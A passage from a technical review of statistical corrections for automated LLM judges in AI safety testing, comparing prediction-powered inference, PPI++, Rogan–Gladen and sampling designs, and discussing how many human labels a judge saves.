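\ell ={}& 18\log(ps) + 2\log\bigl(p(1-s)\bigr) + 42\log\bigl((1-p)(1-c)\bigr)\\
&+ 238\log\bigl((1-p)c\bigr) + N_1\log q + N_0\log(1-q).
\end{aligned}$$

The first four terms come from the cells of the table, and the last two come from the judge-only responses. In the example, without further restrictions, this gives the same answers as PPI++, 6.7% and 6.1%.

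In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to intervals. These could come from outside knowledge of the judge, but their experiments use 75% credible intervals calculated from the same human labels. In the example, the intervals are roughly 0.78 to 0.94 for sensitivity and 0.13 to 0.18 for the false-alarm rate, $1-c$.

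The bounds have no effect when the judge flags 18% of the large set, because the unrestricted fit already satisfies them. If the judge flags 16%, the unrestricted fit lowers the false-alarm rate to 11.9%, which is outside the interval. Enforcing the bound then reduces the estimated failure rate from 5.5% to just under 5%.

Bounds reduce variance, but incorrect bounds introduce a bias that more data will not remove. Shen and colleagues derive this bias for the extreme case in which the analyst fixes both error rates exactly. By their formulas, setting the false-alarm rate one point too high in the example makes the estimate about 1.1 points too low. The same mistake in sensitivity changes the estimate by less than 0.1 points. The false-alarm rate matters more because, when failures are rare, there are many more chances for false alarms than for misses.

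The published variance formulas give these standard errors for the example:

| Method | Judge flags 20% | Judge flags 18% | Standard error at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.1 points |
| PPI++ or unrestricted maximum likelihood | 6.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.7% | 4.0% | 2.8 points |

Two of the corrections give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge would, because the 42 false alarms add more noise to the estimated correction than the judge's extra verdicts remove.

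### What the methods assume about the labels

Prediction-powered inference, PPI++ and unrestricted maximum likelihood all require the labelled responses to be a random sample of the population whose failure rate the testers want. They do not require the judge's error rates to be the same across hazards or attacks, because a random sample includes those differences in the right proportions.

Rogan–Gladen also works with such a sample, and it allows the labelled set to have a different failure rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Suppose the labels come from an earlier test in which half the responses were unsafe. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would have flagged 52.5% of them, so the mean difference would be −2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would then correct 20% to 17.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 6.7%.

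Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, confirmed this in a simulation of judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. They held the test set's true accuracy at 50%, varied the labelled set's true accuracy from 25% to 75%, and kept the judge's error rates constant. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while the difference estimator used in prediction-powered inference did not. But the error rates of the judge of spoken requests described earlier were not constant. Nguyen and colleagues add that if error rates vary between attack methods, a judge can even rank the attacks in the wrong order.

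Sampling by the judge's verdict causes the opposite problem. If people labelled 150 flagged and 150 cleared responses from the example, they would find about 45 unsafe responses among the flagged and one among the cleared. The judge's sensitivity would appear to be 98% and its specificity 59%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate would be −38%. Weighting each group's unsafe rate by that group's share of the full set gives 6.7% again.

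Timm and colleagues chose 400 of their 600 labelled responses so that the automated evaluator had classed half of those 400 as jailbreaks. They calculated their overall miss and false-alarm rates from all 600, so an analyst would need to reweight the labels and recalculate the rates before using them in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Automated attacks can unintentionally produce the same kind of selection. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if an attack stops when an evaluator signals success, the evaluator's errors affect which responses exist to be checked later.

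Analysts also need to avoid using the same labels both to tune the judge and to correct it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* measures the effect on coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value over repeated samples. In its 2026 simulation with 200 labels, coverage was about 95% when the predictor was fixed in advance, but 87.1% when it was fitted to the labels used for the correction. Cross-fitting, which splits the labels into parts and corrects each part with a predictor fitted to the others, raised coverage to 94.0%.

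The problem can be worse with fewer labels. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) converts a judge's scores into probabilities using a fitted curve that never falls as the score rises. With 20 labels, coverage was 81% to 87%. Fitting the curve for each response without using that response raised coverage to 90.5% to 92.5%, but widened the intervals and increased the typical error.

### Comparisons on simulated and real data

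In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods on simulated sets of 2,000 items with an average of 20, 100 or 200 human labels. True rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. They ran each setting 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals.

The judge's uncorrected rate was badly biased in many settings, and its intervals often missed the true rate. All the corrections had coverage close to 90% except Rogan–Gladen, whose intervals were so wide that they tended to cover the true rate too often. Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased with 20 labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the original method. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

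Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, the original prediction-powered method is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and equally precise only if the judge is perfect. When verdicts are yes-or-no and the labelled items are chosen at random, well-tuned PPI++ and maximum likelihood reach the lowest variance possible without further information or assumptions.

They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The data covered three pairs of chatbots, with between 414 and 494 votes per pair, and two judges. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled, estimated the win rate on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times:

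| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 0% in three of six cases | not useful |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |

We learn almost nothing about a win rate from an interval 76 points wide. But these judges were weak and there were fewer than 50 labels to correct them, which is about the worst situation for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

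Lee and colleagues report better results for the Rogan–Gladen method. In their main simulation, with 1,000 judge-only items and 200 labels, coverage stayed close to the intended 95% at every true rate they tried. For six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, coverage was between 95% and 99%, with intervals 18 to 27 points wide. They also shorten the intervals by choosing how many truly correct and truly incorrect items to label, which the method permits. In a safety test, testers can't select truly unsafe responses until someone has labelled them, so this is practical only with an existing labelled collection.

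Shen and colleagues tested their bounds on SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels. They estimated the unsafe rate of a small model, Alpaca-7B, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, the bounds reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by around 9%, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

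The estimate improved more when the responses were divided into three groups by the judge's confidence, with the failure rate and error rates estimated within each group. This reduced the mean squared error by over 30% when labels were scarce. The experiments measured errors in the estimate but did not measure interval coverage. The existing theory doesn't cover how the bounds affect uncertainty, because they reuse labels from the likelihood.

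### Weak judges

The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by $s+c-1$, known as Youden's index. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example it is 0.75, so a one-point error in the flag rate moves the estimated failure rate by 1.3 points. With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.80, the index would be 0.10, and the same error would move the estimated failure rate by ten points. If the true index is close to zero, its estimate may be negative.

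Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found judges this weak in practice. Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers, and asked two judges whether another model's answers were correct. For Gemma 3's biology answers, Youden's index was 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

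PPI++ handles weak judges better because its multiplier shrinks towards zero along with Youden's index. A weak judge therefore has little effect on the estimate, which approaches the average of the labelled sample. Fiedler recommends reporting the index with a confidence interval and making weaker claims when the index is low.

### Rare failures and silent judges

Safety tests often concern failure rates of 1% or less, and none of the methods works well at such low rates. If the true rate in the example were 1%, the judge would flag 15.75% of responses, nearly all of them false alarms. With 300 random labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so it would be negative more than a third of the time. About one sample in twenty would contain no unsafe responses, so the judge's sensitivity could not be estimated from it.

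Unlike Chen and colleagues, Shen and colleagues simulated rates this low. They tested their bounded method at a true rate of 1%, using an excellent judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, 10,000 judge-only responses and 25 human labels. The estimates averaged 2%, but the root-mean-square error was 12 percentage points. Since no estimate can be below zero, a few runs must have produced very large overestimates. The human labels alone would have had an error of 2 points, and the uncorrected judge a bias of 1 point.

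With 100 labels, the bounded method's error was still 7.7 points. At a true failure rate of 2%, its error with the same number of labels was 1.2 points, slightly lower than with human labels alone. The method could therefore work well at one failure rate and much worse at a slightly lower one.

Confidence intervals can also be unreliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model's predictions to choose which items people label, reports severe undercoverage for rare events on one of its datasets. Rare failures are hard to estimate partly because a small sample may contain none. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 300 labelled responses would contain no failures 74% of the time. A standard interval based on that sample would have zero width, although 300 safe responses can only rule out rates above about 1%.

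The extreme case is an automated check that never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in *Catching One in Five*. An automated release gate decided whether each conversation passed. It failed none of 100 conversations, in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. With $q = 0$, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is $c - 1$, which is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise, so the formula recovered none of the defects.

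In a corpus of 220 conversations, however, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, while the gate again failed none. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. The scoring rubric also had no suitable category for many of the defects. The judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under "brand voice".

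The notes would make a better proxy than the gate because they give the correction a nonzero rate to start from. But testers would need paired labels for individual conversations, and a count of 23 defects doesn't show how many conversations were defective. The human labels were also uncertain. When two annotators independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

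Prediction-powered inference still works when the judge's every verdict is "safe". The judge's failure rate is then zero, and the mean difference between the human and judge labels equals the human failure rate on the labelled sample, so the estimate is the same as it would be without the judge.

### When to fit a function of the conditions

Every correction in the example has the Kennedy–O'Hagan form $p = \rho q + \delta$, with a single number for $\delta$ instead of a function:

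| Method | $\rho$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | −13.3 points |
| PPI++ | 0.28 | +1.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | −20.0 points |

All three lines give a failure rate of 6.7% at a flag rate of 20%. Their slopes differ because a change in the flag rate can have different causes. If the change is only a chance difference between two samples of the same responses, the slope of 0.28 is appropriate. If the tested system has become safer and the judge's error rates haven't changed, the right slope is 1.33. Unrestricted maximum likelihood behaves like PPI++, and bounds on the error rates can move its estimate closer to Rogan–Gladen's.

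With a single average, the analyst doesn't need to choose a lengthscale, a prior variance or a measure of distance between hazards. But the average applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. Suppose two-thirds of the prompts are plain requests, with a mean difference of −22 points, and one-third are in cipher, with a mean difference of +4. The overall difference is −13.3 points. If the next test uses equal numbers of each, the correct adjustment is −9 points, and an analyst who still uses −13.3 will report a rate 4.3 points too low. Rogan–Gladen has the same weakness, because overall sensitivity and specificity are also averages over the mix.

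With only two categories, the analyst can estimate the difference in each one separately and reweight them. Modelling the difference as a function $\delta(x)$ is worth the extra assumptions when there are many categories and few labels in each. Dividing 300 labels among eleven hazards leaves about 27 per hazard. At a failure rate near 7%, an estimate from the human labels alone would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points for each hazard. A model that shares information between similar hazards can reduce that error if its measure of similarity is roughly right.

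An analyst can also combine the two approaches. As an extension, Chen and colleagues suggest predicting the human label from both the judge's verdict and the conditions. The analyst averages these predictions over all the responses, then adds the mean difference between human labels and predictions on a random labelled sample. A fitted Kennedy–O'Hagan model could supply the predictions, with cross-fitting to avoid using labels twice.

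The estimated overall rate then stays approximately unbiased even if the model is wrong. In the simulation from *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, intervals built with a crude predictor fixed in advance still had 94.9% coverage and were only 6% wider than those from labels alone. Estimates for individual categories have this protection only if people have labelled a random sample from each category.

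## How many human labels an automated judge saves

How many human labels a judge can save depends on $r$, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels on the same responses.

### The efficiency factor

Suppose people label $n$ randomly chosen responses, and the judge has scored so many others that the analyst effectively knows its flag rate $q$. The weighted estimate from the previous section (PPI++), $\bar h + \lambda(q - \bar j)$, then has the variance

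$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(h) - 2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(h,j) + \lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(j)\right],$$

which is smallest when $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(h,j)/\operatorname{Var}(j)$. Substituting that value gives $\operatorname{Var}(h)(1-r^2)/n$, while human labels alone have a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(h)/n$. Without the judge, testers would therefore need

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

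times as many human labels to reach the same precision. This is the efficiency factor. It is 1.33 at $r = 0.5$, about 2 at $r = 0.7$ and 5.3 at $r = 0.9$. The correlation has to be between labels of single responses. The correlations above 0.94 in *UniSAFE* compare averages over many outputs, so using one of them here would greatly overstate the saving.

For yes-or-no labels, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and true unsafe rate $p$,

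$$r^2 = (s+c-1)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}.$$

In the example from the previous section, the true rate is 6.7%, the sensitivity 0.90 and the specificity 0.85. The judge agrees with people on 85% of responses, yet $r^2$ is only about 0.22 and the efficiency factor is 1.28. With 200 human labels and unlimited judge scores, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error | Human labels needed alone for the same precision |
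|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.8 points | 200 |
| Judge with unweighted correction | 2.5 points | 97 |
| Judge with optimal weighting | 1.6 points | 256 |

Agreement is high because most responses are safe and the judge labels most of those safe. But 70% of the responses it flags are false alarms, so a flag is fairly weak evidence of what a person would decide. The saving also shrinks as failures become rarer. At a true failure rate of 1%, the same judge would have an efficiency factor of 1.04.

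### A limit of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, then $r^2$ is at most one half and the efficiency factor is at most two. They also prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased estimator that uses only the paired labels and the extra verdicts has a lower variance than the optimally weighted one.

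On an exam benchmark, the condition means roughly that the judge is no better at the questions than the model it is marking, which is usually the case when a new model is the best available. In a safety test, a success is a safe response, so the condition means that the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the system misbehaves. Such a judge is no more accurate than a rule that calls every response safe. The judge in the example easily meets the condition, because it agrees with people 85% of the time and the rule would agree 93% of the time.

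Dorner and colleagues' proof for yes-or-no verdicts searches through all possible error rates for the largest $r^2$. A more general proof in the same paper is shorter. Let $g$ be the share of responses with a given verdict that people call unsafe, which in the example is 30% for flagged responses and 0.8% for cleared ones. Once the analyst knows the verdict, the variance left in the human label averages $E[g(1-g)]$, so

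$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{E[g(1-g)]}{p(1-p)}.$$

Now imagine guessing each human label at random, saying "unsafe" with probability $g$. The guess is wrong with probability $2E[g(1-g)]$. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge errs at least as often as the system is unsafe, these guesses do too, so $2E[g(1-g)] \ge p$. Therefore

$$r^2 \le 1 - \frac{p/2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{1}{2(1-p)} \le \frac12.$$

The efficiency factor is then at most $2(1-p)$, or 1.87 in the example. It approaches 2 when failures are rare and the judge catches all of them but raises one false alarm per real failure. With a failure rate of 1%, such a judge would be right about 99% of the time but would only halve the number of human labels needed.

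The same bound applies to the weighted estimator when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, provided its recalibrated probabilities meet a corresponding condition.

More accurate judges can save more labels. If the judge's error rate is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the system's failure rate, the limit becomes $2/\epsilon$. The judge of spoken requests described earlier was wrong on 9% of responses in a sample where 37% were unsafe, and its confusion matrix gives an efficiency factor of 3.1. So judges save the most human work on systems that fail often, where testers least need a precise estimate. To save 90% of the labels at a failure rate of 1%, a judge could be wrong on at most one response in 500.

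### What agreement leaves open

A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge has a small bias or saves any human labels. A judge with 85% agreement can overstate a system's failure rate by 15 points if all its errors are false alarms, or understate it by 15 points if they are all misses. If it errs in opposite directions on two systems, their scores must differ by more than 30 points for its ranking of them to be reliable. Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking leading models, which often differ by a few points, would require agreement above 99% on every model.

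An unbiased judge can still save no human labels. Suppose 5% of responses are unsafe and the judge flags a random 5%. Its overall rate is correct, and it agrees with people on 90.5% of responses. But its verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, so $r = 0$ and the efficiency factor is 1. An analyst who knew that the bias was zero could use the judge's rate directly, but confirming this takes as many human labels as measuring the failure rate.

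Youden's index, $Y = s + c - 1$, is more informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a judge better than chance,

$$4p(1-p)Y^2 \le r^2 \le Y.$$

In the example, $Y = 0.75$, which puts the efficiency factor between 1.16 and 4. The true value, 1.28, is near the bottom of that range, and the same was true of the models tested.

### Measured savings

The main experiment used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. One model's answers were graded against another's, and the largest possible efficiency factor was calculated from the correlation between these grades and those from the real answer key. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts compared chatbot answers, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead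 of its single answers raised the factor on MMLU, to slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. None of these experiments used safety labels, and all the models are now old.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). Eight models judged one another's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Only 6 of the 56 pairings saved any human labels. The best, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, had an efficiency factor of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but the efficiency factor was 0.25, so testers would need four times as many human labels with the judge as without it. On a second benchmark, with images, no pairing saved labels.

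Those results are more pessimistic than necessary because Choi and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen correction, which gives the judge full weight however weak it is. By their formula, the judge in the example would have a factor of 0.28 instead of 1.28. Optimal weighting would have kept all 56 factors at 1 or above, though a weak judge would still save few labels.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) found a similar problem in two tasks with human ratings of chatbot answers. Using a small judge's raw probabilities raised the effective sample size by 2% on the first task and lowered it by 40% on the second. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time on both tasks, so checking coverage would not have revealed that the judge made the estimate less precise on the second task.

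### Using the prompt and choosing the sample

The limit of two applies when testers pick responses to label uniformly at random and the estimator ignores the prompt. Relaxing either condition can save more labels.

An analyst who models the discrepancy as a function $\delta(x)$ can predict the human label from both the verdict and the conditions. The formula for $r^2$ still applies, with $g$ calculated separately for each combination of verdict and conditions. Suppose a third of the responses in the example are to role-play attacks, all of the judge's false alarms occur in that third, and the failure rate and sensitivity are the same there as in the rest. A flag on any other response is then always correct, and the efficiency factor rises from 1.28 to 2.6. If the false alarms were spread evenly, knowing the attack type would add nothing.

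The analyst has to learn this pattern from the labels, though. A sample of 200 would contain about 28 false alarms, enough to notice that they all come from one type of attack but far too few to estimate separate error rates for eleven hazards and eleven attacks.

Testers can also divide the responses into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. If they group the responses by the judge's verdict and label the same fraction of each stratum, the standard error in the example is 1.6 points, the same as with optimal weighting. Combining the two methods doesn't reduce the error further, because both use the same information.

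Sampling the strata at different rates produces the larger gain. The variance is smallest when each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels (Neyman allocation). In the example, the flagged responses are a mixture of safe and unsafe, while nearly all the cleared ones are safe. The flagged responses therefore get 56% of the labels, although they make up 20% of the total. The standard error falls to 1.2 points and the efficiency factor rises to 2.3, above the limit for uniform sampling.

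That gain is somewhat unreliable. Of 200 labels, 88 would go to cleared responses, and there is a 48% chance that none of those 88 would be unsafe. The estimate would then include no missed failures, and the usual formula would give a miss rate of zero with no uncertainty. Testers who use this rule should set a minimum number of labels for cleared responses and use an interval that allows for zero counts.

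### Evidence on stratification

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these gains separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data in which every item had a human label. The data covered three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against cited evidence. The main tests used human labels for a quarter of the items.

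Dividing items into ten strata by the automatic score reduced the mean squared error. Without the strata, the error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large on the preference data and almost three times as large for one question-answering system. After stratification, the best possible straight-line correction reduced the remaining error by only 1% to 5.3%, and more flexible corrections added little on the preference data.

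Unequal allocation was riskier. Liu and colleagues set each stratum's share of the human labels using only the judge's stated probabilities. This halved the mean squared error for one system but increased it by 72% for another. For the second system, the automatic scores in the top stratum were close to 1, which implied that almost all the answers were right. The rule therefore cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of the stratum's answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests. Safety judges that are confidently wrong about ciphers or polite refusals could cause the same failure.

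Stratification can also produce larger errors than simple random sampling if testers ignore the sizes of the strata. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. The typical error was 4.6 points when each stratum got the same number of labels and 2.5 when labels were allocated in proportion to stratum size. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8.

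These datasets support a cautious starting point of proportional sampling within a few score strata, but they contain no red-team results and give little evidence about how much a fitted $\delta(x)$ would add across hazards and attacks. Dorner and colleagues' results on exam questions offer one hint. When they treated MMLU's 57 subjects as separate strata, a weaker judge's factor varied a lot by subject but stayed below two in all of them. For judges slightly stronger than the tested model, the factor exceeded two in at most six subjects.

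### How to divide the budget

So far the judge's scores have been free and unlimited. Suppose instead that a human label costs $c_H$ and a judge's score costs $c_L$, and that the judge scores $M$ responses, including the $n$ that people label. The variance of the optimally weighted estimate is then

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1-r^2}{n} + \frac{r^2}{M}\right].$$

More judge scores reduce only the second term. To get the smallest variance for a total cost of $c_H n + c_L M$, the last dollar spent on either source must reduce the variance equally, so

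$$\frac{1-r^2}{c_H n^2} = \frac{r^2}{c_L M^2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{M}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_H}{c_L}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}}.$$

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives typical costs of $5 for a human judgement and $0.01 for an automated judge's, a cost ratio of 500. With $r^2 = 0.22$, the best mix is about 12 judged responses for each human-labelled one. This number grows with the square root of the cost ratio, so it would only double if human labels became four times as expensive.

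Testers with 200 human labels would want about 2,370 judge scores. Together these cost $1,024 and give the same precision as 250 human labels alone, which would cost $1,250, so using the judge saves 18%. Scoring 10,000 responses with the judge instead would cost another $76 but add only about as much precision as five more human labels, which would cost $25.

At this price ratio, a judge pays for itself if $r^2$ is above roughly 0.008, so almost any judge is worth using, though a weak one saves very little. The requirement is stricter with the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the six pairings where this correction saved labels, Choi and colleagues calculated that a human label must cost more than $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pairing, before the judge saves money.

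*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar rule that is easy to check after a test. The share of the budget spent on trusted labels should equal the share of the variance that comes from having too few of them. In one of its experiments, the trusted labels came from a stronger model, and each cost about 16 times as much as a score from the cheap judge. With 1,000 cheap scores and 50 trusted labels, the labels took about 44% of the spending, but having so few of them caused about 90% of the variance, so more labels would have made the estimates more precise. The cheaper design still ranked systems correctly 94% of the time, so testers who only want a ranking may reasonably choose it.

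### Planning in two stages

Kim turns the variance formula into a way to plan a study. Testers first decide how many human labels they would need without a judge, $n^*$. The judge then scores a large set, and people label a random subset of size

$$n = \frac{1-r^2}{1/n^* - r^2/M}.$$

The number of human labels, $n$, can't fall below $n^*(1-r^2)$, however many responses the judge scores. In Kim's example, the target $n^*$ is 200 and $r^2 = 0.7$, so 65 human labels are enough with 2,000 judged responses. With the judge from the running example, testers would need 160.

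The plan depends on knowing $r^2$ in advance, usually from a pilot. If testers expected 0.7, collected 65 labels and then found that $r^2$ was 0.22, they would have the precision of about 82 labels instead of 200. This mistake is likely when failures are rare. A pilot of 50 responses at a 6.7% failure rate would contain only three or four unsafe ones, so testers could hardly tell a good judge from a mediocre one. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

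Kim also considers giving more labels to categories where the judge predicts human labels less well. For two categories of 500 responses each, with $r^2$ of 0.8 and 0.3, the best design uses 33 labels in the first and 61 in the second. That is 94 in total, compared with about 101 when both categories are labeled at the same rate. The reduction in labels reached 12.9% when the $r^2$ values were 0.8 and 0.1, but was barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

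### Letting early labels guide later ones

Adaptive methods use the results so far to choose which items humans label next. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) starts with uniformly sampled human labels, uses them to predict where the automated annotator will be wrong, then samples groups with larger predicted errors more heavily. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also accounts for the price of each rating source and buys the expensive rating only where it is worth the cost. Weighting the labels keeps the estimate unbiased, as with the unequal sampling described earlier.

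The gains over a simpler design can be small. When Liu and colleagues adapted one such method to their question-answering data, it beat its own uniform-sampling version on 18 of 19 systems, but beat plain proportional stratification on only four. They also used pilot labels to adjust each stratum's share within set limits. The adjusted shares did better than shares based on judge scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight preference tests. Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate also made its 95% intervals too narrow, so they contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

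*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses labels to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. The method draws 20 random subsets and measures how closely the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the full collection. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer labels. The method could help testers decide whether a judge is worth using, as long as the judge's disagreements with other models resemble its disagreements with people. But the chosen subset isn't a simple random sample, so the guarantees for correcting a failure rate don't apply to it.

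Saha and colleagues divide repeated judge queries among responses, with more for those whose scores vary most. Their method needed almost half as many queries as the closest practical alternative for the same worst-case error. Repeated queries reduce the judge's random error but not its bias. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and reliabilities.

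All of these methods treat the judge as fixed, but testers may improve it as they go. *Beyond Static Bias* studies this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and tries to spend little on the bad ones. An ordinary rule switches from the cheap judge to correct labels once the random error in the judge's average is small. The paper's rule keeps querying the judge a little longer if the judge's bias is likely to shrink enough to settle the question. It caps the extra queries at the cost of one correct label.

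In a test with a cost ratio of 500, the average cost-weighted loss from trying inferior options was 4,023 with the new rule and 5,201 without the extra queries. Using only correct labels gave 5,083, so the cheap judge didn't help until the rule accounted for its improvement. But the researchers programmed the judge's bias to shrink with each query and gave the method the rate at which it could shrink. A real judge doesn't become more accurate just from being used. Testers would have to retrain it or rewrite its prompt using human labels, which would come out of the same budget.

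## Whether a fitted correction holds for new models, attacks and judges

Testers would save far more human work if they could fit the discrepancy on systems they have already tested and reuse it on the next one. Whether this works depends on what has changed.

If only the tested model has changed, the judge applies the same rules to responses written differently. A model that explains its refusals at length may set off more false alarms than one that refuses in a single line. The judge's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ can therefore change, as can the part of $\delta$ due to the tested system.

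New attacks change the conditions $x$ to ones where people have labelled nothing, so $\delta(x)$ has to be extrapolated, and a correction averaged over the old attacks reflects the wrong mix of attacks. The gap between human and automated attackers may change too, and that change can't be detected by relabelling responses.

Replacing the judge changes the automated evaluation itself, so the old $\rho$, $\delta$ and $\theta$, which described the previous judge, no longer apply. This is still the cheapest change to handle, because the human labels remain valid. Fiedler points out that testers can run the new judge on responses that people have already labelled. To do this, they need to have kept the responses themselves, not just the error rates.

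### Error rates borrowed from another model

Fiedler studied what happens when testers estimate a judge's error rates on one model and apply them to another. As Lee and colleagues found, the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the rates are the same for both models. Suppose the labels come from model B and the testers want model A's unsafe rate, $p_A$. In Fiedler's formula, rewritten for unsafe rates, the error with unlimited data is

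$$\frac{p_A(s_A-s_B)-(1-p_A)(c_A-c_B)}{s_B+c_B-1}.$$

The judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and the true unsafe rate was 6.7%. If its specificity on the next model is 0.80, correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 12.9%, almost double the truth. If sensitivity fell by five points instead, the estimate would be only 0.4 points too low.

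Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. PPI++ normally chooses its multiplier to minimise variance, but when the labels come from another model, only a multiplier of $1/(s+c-1)$ can remove the bias. Fiedler proves that with this multiplier, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

In Fiedler's simulations, two models differed in accuracy by five points. When the judge's Youden index was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a correction shared by both models was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

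Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro exam questions, applying error rates from Qwen's answers to both models. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The last column uses PPI++ with labels from both models, but no more labels in total.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw scores | Shared error rates | Each model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
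| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

With the shared correction, all four 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, which put the wrong model ahead each time. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting each model with its own labels gave the right sign in biology, but the estimates were still about ten points too high.

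Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's index differs between the models. The biology data clearly fail this check. The maths data pass it, since the intervals for the difference include zero, but the shared correction was still in the wrong direction. The check also requires labels for both models, which removes much of the saving expected from sharing a correction.

### Judges that change and judges that age

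*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and replaced the judge. The judges came from two upgrade paths, Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and MiniMax from M2 to M2.7. The four datasets cover general answer quality, not safety. Of 18 comparisons between consecutive judges, only two showed a clear gain after correction for multiple testing, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No two consecutive MiniMax releases differed by more than 2.2 points.

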